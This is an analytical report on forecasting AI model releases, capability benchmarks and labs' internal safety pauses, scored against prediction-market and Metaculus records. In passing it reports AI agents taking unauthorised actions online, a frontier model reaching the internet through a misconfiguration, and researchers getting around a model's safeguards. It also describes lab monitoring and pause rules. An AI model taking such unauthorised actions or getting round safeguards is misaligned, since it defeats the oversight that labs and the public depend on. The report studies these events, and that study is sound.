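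The best models, people and markets achieve similar accuracy from public information. This may be because most of their remaining error comes from facts that are secret or not yet settled. But they may also share blind spots, especially when the models and people can see the market price. About half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

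### When access helps

Most questions in the intelligence studies were about future events that nobody had yet settled. The classified market usually resolved its questions using public news reports, so it was poorly suited to questions about decisions that would stay secret. The small benefit of access in these studies is therefore weak evidence of how much access helps with decisions that have already been made.

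Inside access improves a forecast more after a decision has been made than before, as an invented example shows. Suppose outsiders correctly give a committee a 60% chance of approving a plan, for an expected Brier score of 0.48 on the original scale. If the committee has already voted, someone who has seen the result can forecast 0% or 100% and score zero. If it has not voted, someone who has talked to the members might be able to separate likely approvals, with an 80% chance, from doubtful ones, with a 40% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, that person's expected score is 0.40, only a sixth lower than the outsiders' score.

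Real decisions can fall between these extremes. A law clerk who knows how the justices first voted, or a cardinal who has seen the first ballot, has valuable information about a result that could still change.

Access to secret information can also make a forecaster too confident. *Keeping Score*, a white paper quoted in a comment on Arb's review, describes experiments in which people gave information more weight when it was secret. This is especially risky while a decision is still open, because a genuine document may record a plan that decision-makers later abandon.

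## How well have outsiders predicted AI model releases?

An AI lab can change a release date until the day of the launch, so even someone who has seen the schedule may forecast the date wrongly. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 in late December 2025 but brought it forward because of competition, according to the background notes to *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold.

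A release forecast can predict whether a model exists, when the lab will release it, who will be able to use it, and how capable it will be. Most scored forecasts concern dates, and the longest record is for OpenAI's numbered GPT models.

### The wait for GPT-5

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, and drew 1,229 forecasters. Their closing median was 14 August 2025, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August. Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), with 113 forecasters, closed with a median of 12 August.

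By then the question was fairly easy, because The Verge had reported on 24 July that OpenAI was preparing an August launch. Earlier forecasts were much worse. Metaculus (2023) also asked for the date in a question linked to possible legislation on language models. It closed on 1 January 2024 with a median of 22 January 2025, six and a half months too early. But the forecasters were suitably unsure, and the middle half of their probability, from June 2024 to 30 August 2025, just included the actual date.

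Forecasts barely improved with eight more months of news. In September 2024, prices on Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* implied a 43% chance that GPT-5 would be released before February 2025 and a 62% chance that it would be released before March. The median release date was therefore about 10 February, still six months too early.

The crowd's Baseline score over the whole life of Metaculus' main question was 7.0, which reflects these misses. Spreading probability evenly over all the available dates would have scored zero. Leaving out the zeros for the nine months between the announcement and the scheduled close raises the crowd's score only to about 9.

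Some of the error in the 2024 forecasts was about what OpenAI would call the model more than when it would release it. In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had intended a model code-named Orion to be GPT-5. OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025, less than three weeks after the traders' median forecast, but called it GPT-4.5. Anyone forecasting the release of GPT-5 therefore also had to predict whether OpenAI would find its model impressive enough for that name.

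Prices could also differ a lot between two markets on the same site. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* and related contracts implied a median release date of about 6 August, which was almost exactly right. Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?*, also from April, gave May, the most likely month, 29% and August only 10%. The prices may come from different days, possibly before and after 4 April, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a change of plans and said GPT-5 would come in a few months.

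### GPT-6 and a simple baseline

OpenAI released GPT-6 much earlier than forecasters expected. In August 2025, a Metaculus user, exmateriae (2025), posted the question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* By October, 16 people had answered, with a median forecast of 9 March 2027. In November there were 17, and the median had moved later, to 27 May 2027. OpenAI launched the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026.

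A simple baseline forecast adds the median gap between earlier numbered models to the date of the last one. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the gaps were about 8, 16 and 33 months. The median of 16 months would have put GPT-5 in July 2024, but it came out in August 2025. That 29-month gap raises the median to about 22 months, which puts GPT-6 in June 2027.

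The table also includes GPT-4, using a forecast by 37 people on a question from Matthew_Barnett (2021), in *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?*

| Model | Forecast made | Median forecast | Actual date | Forecast error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months early | 21 months early |
| GPT-5 | January 2024 | 22 January 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 6½ months early | 13 months early |
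| GPT-5 | September 2024 | about 10 February 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 6 months early | 13 months early |
| GPT-6 | October 2025 | 9 March 2027 | 3 September 2026 | 6 months late | 9½ months late |
| GPT-6 | November 2025 | 27 May 2027 | 3 September 2026 | 9 months late | 9½ months late |

The crowds beat the baseline every time, though only slightly in November 2025. This isn't a great achievement, because the baseline dates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already passed when some of these forecasts were made, so anyone who knew the model wasn't out yet could beat them. An error of around half a year is also large when the release is only a year or so away.

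The forecasters may have overcorrected for the long wait for GPT-5. After two models came later than expected, they predicted a wait of 19 to 22 months for GPT-6, but it took 13. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) lists the October crowd's middle range as 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. The release came before that range, which should happen a quarter of the time if forecasters are well calibrated.

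Traders did better at shorter range. In May 2026, Manifold traders put the chance that OpenAI would release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before 1 June at 9%, and OpenAI did not release one.

Older results on questions about AI in general suggest a similar, modest level of skill. Metaculus reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score equivalent to 0.41 on the original scale, against 0.50 for always saying 50%. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the crowd's error was a little over half that of a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible answers. Those questions covered topics from funding to export bans, so the results are only weak evidence about release dates in particular.

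### Signals before a launch

Outsiders follow several kinds of public signal, and the most reliable ones tend to come last.

| Signal | Date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Press report that GPT-5 was due by summer | March 2024 | GPT-5, over 16 months later |
| Anonymous model on a test site | April 2024 | GPT-4o, two weeks later |
| Altman says GPT-5 is a few months away | April 2025 | GPT-5, four months later |
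| Model name "gpt-5-reasoning-alpha" in published code | July 2025 | GPT-5, within a month |
| Partner's announcement published too early | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, the same day |
| Leaked draft about Claude Mythos | March 2026 | Limited release, under two weeks later |
| Press report that Astra was on the way | 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, two days later |

In March 2024 Business Insider claimed that OpenAI would release GPT-5 that summer. It had real sources, including a chief executive who had recently seen a version of the model. But according to the passages quoted in Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?*, OpenAI was still training GPT-5 and safety testing had no fixed end date, which were good reasons to doubt the claim. A month later the investor David Sacks repeated a rumour that GPT-5 would come out "any day, week or month", a prediction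 that All-In Predictions (2025) marks as wrong.

Signals from test sites are harder to fake but easy to misread. In late April 2024, a strong model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models without knowing who made them. Many users guessed that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but it was a test version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May. Its appearance showed that OpenAI had a new model nearly ready, but not which one.

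Partners can also reveal a launch because they have to prepare for it. On the morning of the GPT-5 launch, the code-hosting company GitHub published its announcement early, including descriptions of the model's versions. Partners' plans are less useful further ahead of a launch. In February 2025 The Verge reported that Microsoft was preparing servers for GPT-5 and expected it in late May, which may be why traders in April wrongly favoured May.

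The Mythos leak was unusually informative. In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a publicly accessible data store. The draft described Claude Mythos as the company's most powerful model so far, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model. That settled whether the model existed, but the public could not use a model of its class until June.

Outsiders had good signals shortly before GPT-6 Astra launched. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* on launch day that the rumours had all been true, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) links to a TechCrunch story from two days earlier. Suspected insider bets have sometimes provided another late signal.

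These cases make signals look better than they are, because people remember a model name found in code when a launch follows and forget the names that never became products. The best signals come late. A year before a launch, a lab has only a plan that could leak. In the final weeks, it has to brief partners, load the model onto servers and write the announcement, and each step creates something else that can leak.

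### Who gets access

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'* (Schoon, 2026) added in its headline that readers couldn't use it yet. A day later, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that the model was reaching business customers and people on the more expensive personal plans. OpenAI planned to give other paying users and outside developers access over the following week. A forecast that was right about the announcement could therefore be wrong by several days about access, depending on how the question defined a release.

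The gap was much wider for Claude Mythos. Because the model was skilled at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, so that they could find flaws in their own software. By early June more than 150 organisations had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

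Polymarket's traders had some idea of the timing. In late April they gave "Claude 5" a 7% chance of being released publicly by 31 May, according to prices copied in Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?* Fable 5 came out nine days after that deadline.

### Fable 5 is withdrawn and returns

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the two new models. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, without giving a date.

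Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi could then bet on when Fable 5 would return for US customers. Either the government had to relax its order or Anthropic had to find a way to comply with it, so traders were forecasting the decisions of two closed institutions. They had no comparable past cases to provide a base rate. The dates below are medians, which assume that the chance of a return was spread evenly between neighbouring deadlines.

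| Forecast made | Forecaster | Median return date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 14 June | Polymarket | 21 June | 10 days early |
| 20 June | FutureSearch | 2 July | 1 day late |
| 23 June | Kalshi | 7 July | 6 days late |
| 23 June | Octagon's model | 16 July | 15 days late |
| 24 June | Polymarket | 1 July | none |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable* reported that the model was available again by 3:30 that afternoon.

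An early forecast on Polymarket gave Claude Fable 5 a 76% chance of returning by 1 July, according to a saved copy of Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). By 23 June that had fallen to 28%. On 24 June it jumped 37 points to 65%, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* Two days later the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the jump may have reflected progress in the talks. Bets on a return by 26 June still lost, because the contract required public access.

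The exact hit on 24 June was partly luck. The median depends on the price of the 30 June contract, and people had traded only $40 worth of it, so its price of 41% meant little. Traders' confidence also didn't last. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* shows the 3 July contract at 99% on 1 July, up about 75 points in 24 hours, so a day before Fable 5 came back, traders gave it only about a 24% chance of returning within the next three days.

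The four Polymarket prices just given (76%, 28%, 65% and 24%) have an average Brier score of 0.64, worse than the 0.50 for a coin flip. This is a rough measure, because all four prices concern a single event and the dates are not evenly spaced. The price was further from the actual outcome on the last day than two weeks earlier. Forecasts of Fed decisions normally improve as the meeting approaches, but here traders seem to have had little information about the talks until the announcement.

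FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, predicted the date of the model's return to within a day. It argued that Anthropic could restore access for American users first and leave the dispute over foreigners for later, and that a new identity-checking policy would make this possible from about 8 July. Instead, the government dropped the controls entirely and the model came back worldwide.

Octagon's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?* (2026) compares Kalshi's prices on 23 June with forecasts from an AI model. The model was more pessimistic than Kalshi about all six deadlines, though the gap was smaller for the last two. Kalshi's average Brier score was 0.17 and the model's was 0.30. The model did better on contracts that expired before access was restored and worse on those that expired afterward, as any forecast more pessimistic than Kalshi's would have done.

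Small differences in wording mattered. Polymarket's contract covered a return *by* 1 July, while Kalshi's covered a return *before* 1 July. A trader who correctly expected Fable 5 to return on 1 July should have bought Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi.

Tech Jack Solutions (2026) falsely reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks, then withdrew the claim. Kalshi's price for a return before July rose from 49% to 69% on 18 June, though the date is the only evidence linking the rise to the report. Octagon's automated analysis still included the false report on 23 June, on the same page that listed the model as disabled.

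Government involvement will probably make access harder to forecast. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An outsider who correctly predicts when a lab will be ready may still have to predict whether officials will object.

### How capable the next models will be

Outsiders have done better at forecasting what models can do, at least when a standard test defines the question. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. They predicted the best score any model would reach on each of five tests by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared their median forecasts with the results.

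| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

All five forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, though only narrowly for software repairs. That baseline is weak in a field that moves this fast, and extending past trends would have been harder to beat. The questions were also easier in one respect than questions about release dates, because any lab could produce the top score, so a delay at one company hardly mattered.

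Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on hacking, partly because many wrongly expected labs to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The same people did worse at predicting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise in the rating for models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.52, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

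Forecasters again have trouble with timing when a question combines a capability with a date. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4* when a model would clearly surpass GPT-4's factual accuracy. The median forecast was 16 November 2024. The answer was 13 May, when GPT-4o came out, so the forecast was again off by six months.

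### Models the public has not seen

Outsiders can be fairly sure that a frontier lab often has a better model than the one it sells, because labs test each model before releasing it. If a lab releases an improved model every four months and tests each one for two months first, it has a better unreleased model half the time, or all the time if testing takes four months.

Outsiders usually learn about delays only afterwards. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed that it had finished training the model seven months earlier, in August 2022. The forecasters of 2021 had expected GPT-4 that month, so they may have been roughly right about when it would exist but wrong about how long OpenAI would hold it before release. Anthropic later wrote that it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. The company was evidently preparing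 the release by early May, when outsiders did not know of a date.

These figures cover only models that were released. If a lab has kept a model to itself for a year and still has not released it, that delay is not included in any average, so the published delays probably make labs look quicker to release models than they are. A lab may also never release a model under its own name, but use it to train or test others.

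People outside the lab sometimes see a private model, but their accounts can be hard to interpret. The chief executive who praised "GPT-5" in early 2024 may have seen an early version of what became GPT-4.5, or something OpenAI abandoned. Governments will learn more, because Anthropic has promised designated US agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test them before a broad release. More people will then know about an unreleased model, but the public still won't be able to check a forecast unless one of them talks or the lab announces the model.

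## Can outsiders predict a lab's internal safety decisions?

A lab has to announce a model to sell it, but it can stop a training run, rewrite a safety rule or shelve a project without telling anyone. Outsiders therefore have fewer cases to learn from than they have for release dates. Most of the known internal decisions date from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work and later described what they did.

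The best-known earlier case is OpenAI's board crisis. On 17 November 2023 four directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, although many outsiders had assumed that a safety scare was the cause. Someone who knew of friction on the board might have expected a dispute eventually, but had no good way to predict which week it would happen or how it would end.

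### Eight decisions and their dates

Several dates in the table are approximate, because the labs often gave only a month or said that a decision followed some event.

| Decision | Taken | Made public | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Unknown | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic starts moving product engineers to security work | April 2026 | About 1 September | Over four months |
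| Anthropic pauses its riskier training | After incidents it disclosed in July | About 1 September | Probably weeks |
| OpenAI finds that its Astra model may be a critical cyber risk | 7 August | 7 August | None |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | July or August | 18 August | Days or weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training again | On or soon after 20 September | 23 October | About a month |
| OpenAI stops training frontier models on the live internet | By 23 October | 23 October | Unknown |
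| Anthropic delays training its next model | By November | 30 November | Unknown |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose its finding about Astra, telling a reporter the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It was slower to disclose its second pause. On 20 September, a misconfiguration let one of its frontier models reach the internet, and the company stopped training work for the rest of the month. The public learned this in late October, when OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models offline, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the* (2026).

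Some safety decisions become public long after they are made. Claude had long been on sale when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

### What outsiders could have known

Public clues usually pointed in the right direction but didn't reveal when a lab would act or what it would stop.

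Semafor notes that before Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive and Google DeepMind's had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. A careful reader might have concluded that the pledge was at risk. Nobody seems to have published a probability that Anthropic would drop it, so there is no forecast to score.

By the summer there were more clues, and an outsider could reasonably have expected some lab to pause something. Labs had reported a string of incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions online. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

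But one official statement that August would have misled forecasters. The day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a step. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that, after incidents of its own, it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* adds that the company had also paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills.

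The two statements may be consistent. Anthropic's earlier argument was about pauses that more capable models might require, and the company said these pauses gave it time to install monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Even so, anyone who took the first statement at face value would have thought a pause unlikely when one had probably already begun.

OpenAI's move to offline training in October was easier to anticipate, because Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier. But lab employees had insisted that offline training was nearly infeasible, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that month that he wasn't sure the safety benefits outweighed the downsides for a company acting alone. Anthropic's example was a better guide to OpenAI's decision than the opinions of the people who knew the engineering best.

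Anthropic's delay in November had the longest public build-up. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A reader of the September essay would therefore have expected some kind of slowdown, but anyone watching only for incidents would have had no warning.

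### What forecasters said

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether any of the three labs would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. At one point 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%, and by October 2025 the forecast had fallen to 0.1%. A version of the question on Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, once stood at 12%. None of the labs seems to have announced such a pause by the deadline, so the lower forecasts did better. This is weak evidence that the forecasters had insight into the labs, because anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have given the same answer.

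A prediction market did poorly at forecasting labs' safety decisions in 2026. Kalshi listed a contract on whether any of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI would pause AI training, development or research for safety reasons before 2027. On 3 June the price implied a 10% chance, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Solflare's undated copy of the listing, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, shows 13%. OpenAI announced a two-week pause eleven weeks after 3 June.

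That pause appears to meet the contract's broad terms. Under Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* rules, a pause in work on a single model is enough. If the exchange counts it, the June price has a Brier score of 1.62 on the original scale, much worse than the 0.50 a 50% forecast would get. The price is weak evidence either way, because people had traded only about $5,000 on the contract in total and $4 in the previous day. The rules also ban the labs' employees from trading, so the people most likely to know of a pause cannot legally correct the price.

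By autumn, traders had become much less sceptical. On 10 October, Polymarket posted that its traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) relayed the post and warned investors that a halt would hurt chip and power suppliers. Neither the post nor the article gives the contract's criteria, its earlier prices, the amount of money staked or the outcome, so the forecast can't be scored from these sources. Its score would be 0.32 if the contract resolved No and 0.72 if it resolved Yes.

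An estimate of 40% looks somewhat high but defensible if a partial pause counted. In the twelve weeks before 10 October, outsiders knew of one period when Anthropic had paused some training. If such pauses started at random at that rate, the chance of a new one within three weeks would be about 22%. Amodei's September essay and Anthropic's new internet restrictions were good reasons to go higher. For the complete halt that 24/7 Wall St. meant, 40% was far too high, since no lab had ever announced one.

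Anthropic's later delay would almost certainly not have counted, because the company announced it a month after the deadline and the delayed run was due to start in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing only that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the delay, so the decision could date from October, when the contract was still open. Traders who foresaw the delay would probably still have lost their money.

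Even a contract with a later deadline could have led to a dispute, because Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, which is not obviously a pause in training. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

### Do published safety policies predict what labs do?

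Outsiders can forecast the Federal Reserve partly because they know how it responds to inflation and jobs. A lab's safety policy seems to provide similar information in writing, since it lists dangerous capabilities and what the lab will do when a model reaches them. If labs followed these policies closely, an outsider would only have to forecast the results of tests for those capabilities.

OpenAI provided the best test so far. Its Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at that threshold while it worked out further safeguards. Axios instead described a duty to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

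OpenAI responded by requiring its strictest security for any work involving Astra and stopping work that didn't meet that standard. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that many of these jobs were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run. But some Astra training had continued because it already met the new requirements. On 3 September, 27 days after the finding, OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra.

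An outsider who had read the policy could have predicted that OpenAI would tighten security and stop some work. The policy was much less useful for predicting how much work would stop or for how long, because OpenAI decided when its safeguards were good enough. A forecaster who took "pause development" to mean a long delay would have expected the release much later than it happened.

Anthropic had faced a similar situation in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. There too the lab followed its policy, releasing the model with stricter safeguards. These are only two cases, but they suggest that crossing a threshold predicts new safeguards better than it predicts a long halt.

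Labs can also change the policy. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI's revision came after a threshold had started to constrain the company. Eleven days after the Astra finding, it announced that it would rewrite its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

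Anthropic's revision removed a promise that could have become very expensive. OpenAI said it wanted to extend its framework to cover training as well as release, and it had already added monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Although the two revisions differ, both mean that forecasters can infer less from a policy about a lab's behaviour next year than about its behaviour next month.

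Anthropic slowed down more after dropping its pledge than it is known to have done while the pledge was in force. A forecaster who took the company's February reasoning literally would have thought a unilateral six-week delay unlikely nine months later. The company seems to have wanted the freedom to choose when to slow down, rather than to rule out slowing down altogether.

Incidents have been a better guide than thresholds. Anthropic's summer pauses and OpenAI's September pause followed incidents, and OpenAI cited an incident along with the Astra finding in explaining its two-week pause. These cases suggest a rough rule that a lab will stop its riskier training for a few weeks after a serious incident and then resume most of it. The rule is based on three pauses at two companies within about three months, and it would have missed Anthropic's delay in November.

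### The labs' reasons and the critics' reply

Amodei argues that a full stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead calls for laws that would slow every leading American company. He says US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so giving up six weeks is a substantial sacrifice for one company to make alone.

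The essay did not satisfy critics who want a much longer slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls it a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more concerned with Anthropic's reliability, and writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing when that is to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

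Adler's objection matters most for forecasting. He told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. The labs partly concede this. *Anthropic verschiebt nächstes Modelltraining* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Amodei presents most of Anthropic's new measures as experiments or one-off steps. Outsiders therefore have little reason to assume that the company will repeat them.

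Anthropic is an example of how far a lab's practice can differ from what it recommends. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop even stronger ones. For now, Anthropic waits 14 days. One plausible reason for the gap is that a law would also bind its rivals. Still, a forecaster should start from what a lab has done on its own and treat its policy proposals as a sign of the direction it may take.

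### Why these forecasts are hard to score

A forecasting question can close before a lab's decision becomes public. If a forecasting site had asked whether OpenAI would pause training in the second half of September, the question would have resolved No on 1 October, and three weeks later everyone would have learned that the correct answer was Yes. A question on whether Anthropic would pause any training before September would have closed about a day too early.

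Questions that count only disclosed pauses reward forecasters for predicting what a lab will admit rather than what it will decide. Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of pausing some training in a given quarter and discloses 60% of its pauses in time to count. A question on whether it will pause would then resolve Yes 30% of the time. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of a pause at 50% would have an average Brier score of 0.50, while one who says 30% would have a better score of 0.42.

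The pauses that labs disclose are also unlikely to be typical. By August every major lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios, yet all the pauses in the table come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other labs may not have paused anything, or they may have paused without disclosing it. OpenAI and Anthropic had something to gain from disclosure, because both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Nolan's account, were competing to look the most attentive to safety.

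Some reported decisions may never be confirmed. In late September, the newsletter Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI had scrapped a model's release after its researchers raised safety concerns. This is weak second-hand evidence. If OpenAI never confirms which model it was or why it held the model back, nobody can fairly score a forecast about the decision.

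The word "pause" can also refer to different things. Cornelißen separates three things that Anthropic slowed in the autumn: pretraining of the next model, public release of new frontier models, and use of those models in its own research. OpenAI stopped other kinds of work over the summer, including some tests and, for a time, any research runs in which models could execute code. The table shows how the main events would resolve two forecasting questions on a plain reading, setting aside the questions' deadlines.

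| Event | Kalshi (any training or research) | Metaculus (all runs above a certain size) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Yes | Probably not |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's pause in late September | Yes | Possibly |
| OpenAI's move to offline training | No | No |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Probably | Unclear |

Kalshi's wording is so broad that routine events could satisfy it. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, staff should pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Each such interruption is a pause in AI research for safety reasons. Metaculus' wording is too narrow because it requires a lab to announce a halt to every run above some size. A lab could stop its most dangerous work for months without meeting that condition.

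Outsiders also have trouble checking how long a delay lasted and what caused it. They didn't know that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so they have only its word that the start slipped by six weeks. Large training runs can slip because chips arrive late or an experiment fails, and a company would rather describe such a delay as caution. Anthropic's move of more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work makes its safety explanation more believable, though that figure comes from the company too.

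### What outsiders can now check

Policy revisions have become the easiest of these decisions to verify. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A lab that drops a promise from a covered framework must therefore publish the change, so forecasters can expect a question about it to resolve clearly within weeks.

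The law is less useful for checking forecasts about pauses. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, and must also send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These reports are largely confidential, and developers don't have to announce that they have stopped a training run. Under the European Union's rules, most of the detail likewise goes to regulators. Officials may soon know a good deal about labs' internal decisions, while outsiders remain unable to check any more forecasts than they can now.

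When labs launch a model, they publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. System cards can reveal earlier decisions about that model, but they do not cover models the lab cancelled. Since its stock market debut on 19 November, Anthropic also has to file regular reports to investors and can face penalties for misleading them. These reports may disclose delays large enough to affect revenue, though securities rules do not specifically require companies to report a postponed training run.

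Outside reviewers can see more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could confirm whether a run stopped, when the company decided to stop it and what it had planned before. This would help forecasters only if the evaluators were free to publish those dates, including for decisions the company would prefer not to discuss.

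## What does the record on secret weapons programmes say about state AI programmes?

A lab has customers, investors and some legal duty to disclose what it does, but a government can classify an AI project and never mention it. As a result, there is no scored record of forecasts about secret state AI programmes. The nearest equivalent is the set of estimates that American and British intelligence agencies made during the Cold War of other countries' progress towards nuclear weapons, many of which are now declassified.

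The agencies were outsiders to the governments they studied, but they had spies, intercepted messages and satellites. People with only public information should expect to do worse, at least at finding out what a state has already built.

### Six estimates and what happened

| Programme | American estimate | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | July 1948: mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Tested on 29 August 1949 | Miss about capability |
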